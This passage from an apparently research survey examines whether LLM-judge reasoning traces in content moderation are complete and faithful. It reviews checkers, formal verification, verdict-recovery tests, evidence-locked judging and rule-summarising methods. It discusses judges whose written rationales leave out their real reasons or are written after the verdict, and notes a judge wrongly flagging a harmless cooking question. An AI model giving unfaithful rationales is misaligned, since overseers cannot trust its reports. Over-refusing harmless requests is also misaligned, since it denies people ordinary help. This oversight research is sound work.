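Few planted errors fooled all three checkers, and Mittal and Arike suggest that combining the checkers could detect over 98% of these errors. But if the forum flagged a step whenever any one checker did, it would also flag at least 29.6% of correct steps, because DeepSeek alone wrongly flags that share.

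The results may be worse for moderation, because moderation traces are nearly all words. The errors that o4-mini caught were in steps with more mathematical symbols, on average, than the errors it missed. A changed number or sign gives a checker something definite to compare with the previous line. When o4-mini accepted a bad step, it tended to affirm in its explanation that the step followed, so reading the explanation would not have revealed the mistake.

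### Why incomplete traces get high marks

For the solutions with deleted steps, the checkers rated coverage from 0 to 4. A score of 4 means all the reasoning is present, 3 means most of it is, and 2 means several important steps are missing. Mittal and Arike compared these ratings with reference scores from GPT-4.1, which also had the original solution and a list of the deleted steps when it produced those scores.

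| Middle steps deleted | Reference score | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.47 | 3.82 | 3.90 | 3.75 |
| 30% | 3.06 | 3.74 | 3.86 | 3.63 |
| 50% | 2.44 | 3.39 | 3.67 | 3.26 |
| 70% | 2.17 | 2.95 | 3.29 | 2.91 |

With 70% of the middle steps removed, the average rating was still about 3. The checkers were also poor at telling which solutions were missing more steps. Even at 70% removal, the rank correlation between their ratings and the reference scores was at most 0.33, and DeepSeek's ratings at the two lowest removal levels were essentially unrelated to the reference scores.

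Mittal and Arike suggest that the checkers treat a coherent text as complete. This is plausible because deleting a step leaves the remaining sentences true and in the right order, so there is no false sentence for a checker or a human reader to find.

The size of the overrating is less certain, because the reference scores come from a model rather than from people. GPT-4.1 may have been too strict because it was told that steps were missing. Some deleted steps may also have been unnecessary, such as stating the division that takes 2x = 6 to x = 3.

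More recent models have not solved the problem. Zhao and colleagues tested eighteen checkers on the traces of rule-based decisions in RGDT-Bench. The prompt told the language-model checkers to require every specified ground, even if one was enough to settle the decision. Among traces that led to correct decisions, the best checker separated complete from incomplete ones with an AUROC of only 0.57, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.56. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.71 when the test also included wrong decisions, so much of its apparent skill probably came from recognising wrong decisions. The forum's trace about the phone number is one of the harder cases because its verdict is right.

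One of the checkers, Llama-3.1-70B, passed 98% of the complete traces but caught only 10% of the incomplete ones. Zhao and colleagues then trained a 9-billion-parameter model on examples labelled complete or incomplete. It reached an AUROC of 0.69 but caught only 34% of the incomplete traces. The same model trained only on whether decisions were correct caught 21%, so training on completeness labels evidently helps.

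### How checkers fill gaps

A checker can also supply a missing step itself without noticing. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LogicGraph*, show this happening in a proof. One of their logic problems includes this rule, in abbreviated form:

Rule 5: Operational ∧ Dispensers → Controlled

The symbol ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "if … then". The model QwQ-32B had already derived Operational, and the problem stated Dispensers as a fact. It concluded Controlled from these two alone, without citing Rule 5. Writing ⊢ for "is enough to prove" and ⊬ for "is not enough to prove":

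Operational, Dispensers ⊬ Controlled

Operational, Dispensers, Rule 5 ⊢ Controlled

Wu and colleagues' method rejected the step, although the language models they used as checkers accepted it. In their method, a language model translates each step into formulas, and Prover9, a theorem-proving program, tests whether the conclusion follows from the premises the step cites.

The conclusion was true, since Rule 5 was part of the problem. A language model that has read the whole problem can easily confirm that Controlled is right and overlook that the cited premises do not establish it. Prover9 cannot make this mistake because it receives only the cited premises and has no background knowledge.

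In a logic exercise, leaving out an obvious rule does little harm. In a judge's trace, the missing premise may be the one that people dispute. Suppose the member posts the inhalers again without the phone number, and the judge writes: "The member is giving away inhalers, which are prescription medicines. Rule A bans trading in prescription medicines. Violation." In symbols, the trace contains:

Gift ∧ Medicine

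Rule A: Trade ∧ Medicine → Violation

Violation doesn't follow here without the added premise Gift → Trade. A checker that assumes gifts count as trading will add that premise without comment and pass the trace. This is especially likely if the checker and the judge are versions of the same model, since they may well share the assumption. A formal verifier would reject the trace until it included the premise, which is the choice of interpretation the judge should have stated.

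But formal verification would be harder on the forum than in LogicGraph. Wu and colleagues generated their problems from formulas, so each sentence had a known translation. On the forum, a language model would have to decide how to translate "giving away". Translating it as Trade would fill the gap in the argument before Prover9 checked it. Formal verification also cannot help with the original trace. "The post contains a phone number" and "Rule B bans phone numbers" prove a violation, so Prover9 would correctly accept an argument that never mentions Rule A.

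Wu and colleagues also compared the methods with human annotators, who were graduate students among the paper's co-authors. Language models used directly as checkers were given reference proofs, and agreed with the annotators on 77% to 87% of steps and 71% to 84% of whole proofs. The versions with Prover9 had no reference proofs, yet agreed with the annotators on 98% to 99% of steps and about 95% of whole proofs.

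Besides filling gaps, language models also reject valid steps that combine several inferences, which adds to the difference. In one proof, either of two possibilities led to the same conclusion, and the model drew that conclusion in a single step. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp called the step invalid, but Prover9 confirmed it. Wu and colleagues' proof with the missing rule shows how gap-filling happens, but they do not count the two kinds of error separately, so their results don't show how often it occurs.

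To label the traces in RGDT-Bench, Zhao and colleagues first had a language model extract what each trace stated. To keep the model from adding reasons that a trace left out, they told it not to fill gaps or correct errors, and they didn't show it the reference reasons. An ordinary program then compared the extracted statements with the reference. The labels matched the combined judgment of three experts on 87% of the traces the experts reviewed. The forum could use the same two steps, but it would need its own reference reasons.

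### Turning completeness into questions

A list of required points spares the checker from having to imagine everything the trace could have mentioned. For the inhaler post, the forum could ask:

1. Does the trace state whether the post breaks Rule B?
2. Does the trace state whether the post breaks Rule A?
3. Does the trace state whether "trading" includes gifts?

For the trace about the phone number, the answers are yes, no and no. The checker only has to look for a sentence that addresses each point. The forum could also require the checker to quote that sentence, which would make it harder to credit the trace with something the checker had supplied itself.

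Mittal and Arike's reference scores suggest that such a list helps a judge notice missing steps. When 70% of the middle steps were missing, GPT-4.1's average score fell from 2.95 without help to 2.17, on the same scale, when it had the original solution and the list of deletions.

Lee and colleagues used a checking model to grade their predictions of Korean court orders. For every issue in a case's tree, the model checks whether the trace mentions the issue and whether it reaches the court's conclusion on it. A trace earns 5 points for predicting the court's final order. For each of the *N* issues below the main claim, it earns 2/*N* points for mentioning the issue and another 3/*N* for resolving it correctly, so the maximum score is 10.

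Two groups of licensed lawyers applied this scheme to traces for 44 cases, and their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.87. Agreement between the lawyers and the GPT and Gemini models ranged from 0.62 to 0.74. It was 0.53 for Gemma-3-12B and 0.20 for the 4-billion-parameter version, so a weak model can be an unreliable checker even with a list to follow.

These figures are for total scores, and half the points depend on the final order, which anyone can compare with the judgment. Raters could therefore agree well on the total while disagreeing about the issues. An incomplete trace can also get a fairly high total. Suppose that "violation" is the right verdict for the inhaler post, and that the forum's three questions are its issues. The trace about the phone number would earn 5 points for the verdict, 2/3 for mentioning Rule B and 1 for applying it correctly. It would score about 6.7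 out of 10 despite missing two of the three issues, so the forum would learn more from the separate answers than from the total.

Lee and colleagues also had models give each trace a single overall score from 0 to 10. The models had the full court judgment and descriptions of what various scores meant, but they agreed with one another less than when they answered separate questions. This is good evidence that separate questions make checking more consistent, but consistent checkers can still share a mistake. For example, the checking model that was more generous than the lawyers accepted legal concepts that were similar to the required ones but not the same.

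Writing the list is the hard part. Lee and colleagues could take theirs from a court's reasoning, but the forum has no equivalent source. It could generate a question for each rule automatically, but someone has to notice that "trading" is unclear before the list can include a question about it. The forum can then reuse that question for every post about medicines. No such list would have prepared the forum for the template for forged prescriptions, which neither rule covers.

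A list written by a model may also be incomplete. Wu and colleagues gave models conclusions that each had between 2 and 19 separate proofs, and asked for as many of the proofs as possible. Each proof rests on a minimal set of premises, so the task resembles listing every sufficient reason for a verdict. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, found at least one valid proof for 96% of the problems, but on average only 60% of the available proofs. When there were eight or more, it found 48%. Newer models probably do better, but if the model writing the list stops early, the list would miss the same kind of reason that the judge's trace misses.

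### Recovering the verdict from the trace

The forum can test whether a trace supports its verdict by giving a second model the trace without the verdict and asking what the judge decided. The forum would also have to remove sentences that state the verdict, such as "The post therefore breaks the forum's rules", because the second model could copy the answer from them.

Jia and colleagues use a version of this test to measure what they call sufficiency. They calculate how uncertain the second model is about the answer *A* after reading the trace *C*. If *q* is the probability it gives to each possible answer *a*, the uncertainty in bits is:

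H(*A* | *C*) = −Σ *q*(*a* | *C*) log₂ *q*(*a* | *C*)

If the second model gives "violation" a probability of 99%, the uncertainty is 0.08 bits. If it considers both verdicts equally likely, the uncertainty is 1 bit. This measures only how sure the second model is, so the forum should also check that that model chose the same verdict as the judge.

The test catches vague traces. "I have considered both rules and the member's circumstances carefully" could precede either verdict, so the second model would have to guess. But the second model can also fill gaps in a trace. If a trace states only that the member offered inhalers to strangers, the second model may answer "violation" because it assumes any forum would ban this.

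*The Alien Space of Science* (2026) proposes a similar test and classifies it as a causal test of faithfulness. It also proposes removing the steps that an explanation cites, which does test causes. The recovery test cannot show what caused the verdict, because it changes nothing about the judge. It shows that a reader could reach the verdict from the trace, but not that the judge reached it that way. Jia and colleagues point out that whether a model needed its trace "cannot be read off transcripts alone". Finding out requires an experiment on the judge, such as replacing its trace.

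The judge that reacts to names of medicines would easily pass the recovery test with its trace about Rule B. A judge that wrote its rationale after deciding would also pass, since it would write the text to support that verdict. The judge that applies both rules and counts gifts as trading would pass too, although its trace leaves out Rule A. The phone number settles the verdict on its own, so adding the second reason would hardly improve the score.

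Jia and colleagues found that their measure agreed with another sign of faithfulness. They compared two models on science questions where a hint had changed the answer. Language models judged that Qwen3-8B's traces acknowledged the hint's influence 89% of the time, compared with 54% for a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Qwen's traces also left the second model less uncertain. But this compares only two models, and a measure unrelated to faithfulness would rank them correctly half the time. One of their measures of whether the answer depends on the trace ranked them in the wrong order.

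Asking a model whether a text is sufficient to infer the verdict may be less reliable than asking it to infer the verdict from the text. Namazov and colleagues compared language models' judgments with a lawyer's on whether passages from court cases were enough to infer the outcome. Agreement was at best fair, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.2 and 0.4, and the sample of 30 documents was too small for a reliable estimate.

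### The checks on the inhaler post

The table applies each check to the forum's example. It includes three checks from earlier experiments: asking whether acting on the explanation would work, having the judge write its trace again, and swapping an irrelevant detail.

| Check | What it needs | Fault it catches | Fault it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does each step follow? | The trace and a model as checker | "The member asks for no money, so this is a sale" | Silence about Rule A, since every step about the phone number follows |
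| Formal verification | The trace, facts and rules as formulas | An unexplained leap from "giving away" to "trading" | Silence about Rule A; a translation that already treats gifts as trading |
| Is the trace complete? | The post, the rules, the trace and a model as checker | Large gaps, such as a verdict with no rule cited | Often, silence about Rule A |
| List of required points | A list of points for the post | Silence about Rule A or the meaning of "trading" | Points missing from the list; points the judge mentioned but did not use |
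| Recover the verdict | The trace without its verdict, and a second model | A trace that could precede either verdict | Silence about Rule A; a judge that really reacted to the inhalers |
| Would deleting the phone number be enough? | The post, the rules, the trace and a capable checker | Silence about Rule A, if the checker counts gifts as trading | The judge's own reading of "trading", if it differs from the checker's |
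| Write the trace again | Repeated runs of the judge | Reasons or verdicts that vary by chance | A trace that never affects a stable verdict |
| Swap "joined today" for "member since 2012" | Runs of the judge on both versions | An unmentioned influence of the member's history | Any influence that nobody thought to test |

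## Judging procedures meant to make traces more complete

Some researchers have changed the judging procedure, rather than checking finished traces, so that the judge has less room to leave out a reason or to justify a verdict it has already reached. These designs go further than prompts that ask for every rule. One limits what the judge may base its verdict on, another makes it list the violated rules, and a third leaves the judge unchanged and summarises its behaviour over many cases.

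### Evidence before preference

*Faithful or Fabricated?* proposes a procedure called Proof-Before-Preference for judges that compare two summaries of a document. The judge first writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, quoting the passages that support them, but may not yet state a preference. The procedure then locks the notes, and the judge uses only them to score each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion. The combined scores decide the verdict.

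If the judge follows the procedure, its scores come only from its notes, which strengthens the premise that the verdict depends on the trace. The procedure helps less with unmentioned influences, since a line such as "joined today" could still affect what the judge writes in its notes.

The experiment tested this with labels stating whether a language model or an older extractive program (one that copies sentences from the document) had written each summary. There were five conditions:

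- Blind: no labels.
- Truth: correct labels.
- Flip: the two labels swapped.
- Placebo: credible-looking badges that carry no information.
- Reveal-after: the judge gives a verdict with swapped labels, then sees the correct ones and may change its mind.

In most of the tests, one language model wrote both summaries as paraphrases, so a tie was usually the right answer. Two people checked 100 of the pairs. One called 94 of them ties, and the other called 92 ties.

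Without labels, judges using the locked notes declared a tie in 82% to 94% of comparisons, while judges using a plain prompt never did. After seeing the true labels, judges changed their verdicts in 5% to 22% of cases with locked notes, 76% to 85% with the plain prompt, and 76% to 82% with a prompt that listed the criteria but locked nothing.

These differences are large but hard to interpret. The plain prompt, as printed, offers "Tie" as an answer, but the discussion of the results describes these judges as forced to pick a side. If they could not declare a tie, their failure to do so is uninformative. The prompt that listed the criteria already produced ties in 71% to 84% of comparisons, so the lock can account for only the improvement beyond that.

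A judge that gives every summary the same scores would also declare a tie every time. Ruling this out would require testing the locked procedure on summaries of clearly different quality. The paper reports that judges almost always preferred a language model's summary to an extractive one, but it doesn't report which prompt the judges used.

The effect of the labels under the plain prompt is odd too. The table shows how often each judge chose summary 1 in 1,000 comparisons:

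| Judge | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral-7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr-7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

The true labels attributed summary 1 to the language model, and the swapped labels attributed summary 2 to it. A judge that favoured the language model's label should have moved to summary 2 when the labels were swapped. None did, and three of the five chose summary 1 exactly as often as before. The paper counts this as strong anchoring under true labels and almost none under swapped ones. A simpler explanation is that adding any labels pushed most judges towards the first answer. The paper reports randomising the order of the summaries, which should have prevented this, but then it is unclear what else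 led the judges to choose summary 1.

With the plain prompt, Mistral and Zephyr chose summary 1 every time, whether the labels were true or swapped. But when they were given swapped labels first and true labels afterwards, they switched away from summary 1 in 76% and 82% of cases, respectively. The correction may have acted as a hint that the first answer was wrong. If so, the locked notes made the models less likely to change a verdict when challenged, which is useful but different from making them ignore labels.

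The paper also reports that explanations changed a great deal even when the verdict stayed the same. It measures this "explanation drift" from the cosine similarity of two explanations, which is 1 for texts with the same direction in a model's numerical representation, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones:

drift = (1 − cosine similarity) / 2

The reported drift of 0.75 to 0.81 implies a similarity between −0.50 and −0.62, but two explanations of the same pair of summaries should share most of their vocabulary and have a clearly positive similarity. In the paper's tests of wordier and more confident summaries, the drift was 0.08 to 0.28, which implies a believable similarity of 0.84 to 0.44. The higher drift figures probably come from a different formula or a mistake, so they are not evidence about the explanations.

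The judges had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. The printed prompt for the locked procedure combines the notes, the scoring and the verdict, and includes the summaries and their labels, so the lock may have been only an instruction that nothing enforced.

Singh (2026), in *Evidence Lock Before Commitment*, enforced the lock by using separate calls to the model. In the first call, the model read both answers and recorded criteria and evidence without choosing a winner. In the second, it received only that record, so the verdict had to depend on the written evidence. Singh tested this procedure with stronger judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, on 1,500 pairs of answers with known human preferences.

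Compared with a single call that asked for the same kinds of evidence, locking lowered Claude's agreement with people from 76.0% to 71.7% and GPT-5's from 75.6% to 70.0%. It also raised the share of verdicts that changed when the answers swapped places, by 9.5 points for Claude and 8.0 points for GPT-5. Asking for evidence in one call did not cause either problem. With Claude, the locked procedure also used more than three times as many tokens as ordinary judging.

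Nor did it make the explanations more complete. Another model checked whether Claude's explanations included the criterion that had decided the matter for the human raters. They did so 73.4% of the time with ordinary judging and 65.2% with locked evidence. Singh suggests that the record leaves out distinctions that the second call can no longer recover. (Some of the lost agreement may come from ties. Every pair had a human favourite, so a tie counted as a disagreement, and locking may well make judges declare more ties.)

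The forum could use its rules as the criteria. The judge would then have to write a note on Rule A as well as Rule B, so its trace would have to cover more than the phone number. Requiring a note for each rule would provide this benefit even without the lock. With the lock, a careless note could cause a serious error. If the note on Rule A reads "offers four inhalers to strangers", the second call would have no record that the inhalers were free, and may find a violation without considering what "trading" means.

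A forum could instead decide once how to interpret its rules. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, have a model turn scoring instructions into a checklist, then use the same checklist for every text. The judge answers each item and cites evidence, which a program checks against the text where it can. On one set of student essays, GPT-4o's agreement with human scores rose from 0.44 to 0.71, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Unlike the older methods in that comparison, the new method also adjusted its scores using 200 human-scored examples, but Hong and colleagues report that this adjustment alone does not explain the gain.

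The forum's checklist might include the question "Does the post offer medicine, whether for money or free?" Anyone could then see that the forum counts gifts as trading, and the judge would apply that reading to every post. But if a model wrote the checklist and nobody reviewed it, the model would have made that choice for the forum.

### Fixed stages that end in a list of rules

A member who wants to repost mainly needs to know which rules the post broke. *LPG* describes the Latent Policy Guardrail, which is designed to list those rules quickly. In three fixed stages, it analyses the user's intent, selects and assesses the policy clauses that may apply, and returns "safe", or "unsafe" with the numbers of the violated clauses.

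During training, a larger model wrote out the first two stages in words, and the guardrail learned to compress them into ten latent tokens (internal vectors that a person cannot read) instead of writing them out. The moderator would see only something like "unsafe, policy 1, 2". The design is meant to strengthen the premise that the trace names every sufficient reason, but it removes nearly everything else a trace contains.

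In return, the guardrail is fast, taking about 0.75 seconds per case, compared with 8.4 seconds for Qwen3-4B when reasoning in words. Its average accuracy on two benchmarks was 84.5%, against 71.1% for Qwen3-4B. Most of that lead comes from one benchmark, where each case has only one policy clause and the guardrail had trained on similar cases. On the other, which has longer lists of rules, it scored 72.2%, barely above the 71.8% of an older guardrail, DynaGuard-8B.

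The hidden stages seem to affect the verdicts, since accuracy on the second benchmark fell to 68.1% without any latent tokens. Accuracy was about one point higher with written-out reasoning than with ten latent tokens, but each case took nearly five times as long. A forum that used latent tokens would gain speed but lose a readable analysis.

These accuracy figures cover only the choice between "safe" and "unsafe". *LPG* does not report how often the list of clauses was right or complete. The training data gives some reason to doubt the lists, since only 7.5% of the unsafe examples broke more than one clause. The larger model also had the correct verdict before it wrote its analysis, so the guardrail learned from justifications of a known answer.

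Other studies have scored the lists, and incomplete or wrong ones are common. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, gave models conversations along with policies of 16 to 33 rules on average, of which about six were violated. The table shows how often a model listed exactly the violated rules, when it had to read the whole policy and when it judged one rule at a time:

| Policy | GPT-5.5, whole policy | GPT-5.5, rule by rule | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, rule by rule |
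|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent rules | 54.0% | 47.8% | 38.6% | 46.5% |
| Rules with exceptions and conditions | 35.3% | 51.5% | 2.0% | 42.3% |
| The same, with invented concepts | 12.9% | 12.1% | 0.2% | 8.0% |

Judging rule by rule helped gpt-oss-safeguard a great deal where rules affected one another. Some of that gain may come from how Zhang and colleagues organised the relevant parts of the policy for each question. A judge asked only about Rule A cannot answer by pointing to the phone number. The method needs a separate call for every rule, so a long policy would take many calls, but the forum's two rules would take only two.

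Training can also reward the list of violated rules directly. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) trains a guardrail to write a readable analysis and then list every violated rule. (Capital One's judge of the same name is a different system.) A perfect list gets a reward of 1, while a list with only one of two violated rules gets about 0.33. The forum's judge has no such penalty for stopping at Rule B.

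On the researchers' own test set, the largest version of the guardrail was exactly correct in 77.1% of cases, compared with 52.7% for GPT-5.2. But half of the test cases broke no rule, so the correct list was empty. By calculation from the paper's error rates, the guardrail's list was exactly right for about 57% of the cases that did break a rule, and GPT-5.2's for 47%. On another benchmark, GPT-5.2 led by 82.9% to 70.7%. The reward does not check whether the analysis is true, and Feng, Ding and colleagues caution that the analysis is not a verified account of how the model reached its answer.

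If such a guardrail listed both rules for the inhaler post, the member would know to remove more than the phone number. The moderator could also infer that the guardrail had counted a gift as trading, although the list wouldn't state this. A list with only Rule B would be as ambiguous as the forum judge's original trace.

The forum could resolve the ambiguity by editing the policy instead of the post. *LPG* tested existing models in a similar way, by deleting every rule that an unsafe example broke so that the right answer became "safe". Qwen3-4B changed its verdict to "safe" in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B changed its verdict in only 36%, although it was trained specifically to apply written policies.

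If the prompt contains only Rule A, the judge should still answer "violation" only if it counts gifts as trading. If the prompt contains neither rule and the judge still answers "violation", it is reacting to something outside the policy, such as the names of medicines.

### Summaries of a judge's overall behaviour

One trace about one post is little evidence of how the judge interprets "trading" in general. In *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025) try to recover a judge's general rules from its verdicts on many cases. They do not use the judge's own trace, so their method cannot make that trace more faithful. But the moderator can compare the trace with the recovered rules, which helps test the premise that nothing unmentioned affected the verdict.

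The first part of the method, CLoVE, explains single verdicts in a "because … despite …" format. In one example, a judge wrongly labelled a question about cutting the heads off fish as harmful. The explanation was that it did so because of "cutting off heads" and "distressing imagery", despite the "culinary context" and "genuine inquiry". CLoVE produces such an explanation in three steps:

1. A separate language model suggests concepts that support each possible verdict.
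2. A program called LIME removes words from the text at random, runs the judge on the altered versions, and estimates which words push it towards each verdict.
3. Another language model discards any concept that those words do not support.

LIME can detect both reasons for a verdict on the inhaler post, unlike a test that deletes one thing at a time, because some of the altered posts it generates would lack both the medicine and the phone number.

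The concepts are less certain, because the same word can be evidence for several of them. If "inhalers" influences the verdict, the language model may accept "trading in medicine" as the reason, even though the judge may be reacting only to the names of medicines.

The second part, GloVE, combines these explanations into a short set of rules. It groups similar concepts, has a language model propose a common name for each group, and uses a program that estimates whether the original concepts imply the new name. Given a few thousand forum posts, it might produce the rule "violation if the post offers medicine, despite being free of charge". The moderator would know how the judge reads Rule A, even if none of its traces discussed what "trading" means.

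Gajcin and colleagues tested how often such rules gave the same verdict as the judge, using two judges that detect harmful content, Granite Guardian and Llama Guard:

| Dataset | Granite Guardian | Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 98% | 97% |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 95% | 97% |
| AgentHarm | 88% | 93% |
| SafeRLHF | 84% | 70% |
| OpenAIMod | 83% | 57% |
| XSTest | 74% | 60% |
| BeaverTails | 71% | 73% |

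The highest figures, on HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, are the least informative because those datasets consist of harmful requests, so a single rule that labels everything harmful would match a good judge almost perfectly. XSTest is the closest to a set of edge cases because it includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, and the rules matched Llama Guard's verdicts on it only 60% of the time. An older method based on single words matched Llama Guard's verdicts more often than the rules did on five of the seven datasets.

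People also struggled to understand GloVE's rules, as Gajcin and colleagues acknowledge. In a study, 18 of the researchers' colleagues read a summary of a judge's rules and predicted its verdicts on ten XSTest prompts. Those given GloVE's rules were right 60% of the time and those given the older method's rules 58%, a difference that was not significant. Participants rated GloVE's rules as more useful than the older method's, but no group worked without a summary, so the study does not show whether either kind helped.

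The method also takes a lot of computation, because LIME runs the judge many times on every post. And it could remove the detail that the moderator needs. If the judge always counts gifts as trading, the word "free" will have little effect on its verdicts, and CLoVE may discard "free of charge" from the explanation. The remaining rule, "violation if the post offers medicine", would describe the judge accurately but wouldn't alert the moderator that the judge had settled a disputed question. The forum could discover this by giving the judge pairs of posts that differ only in whether the member asks for money.
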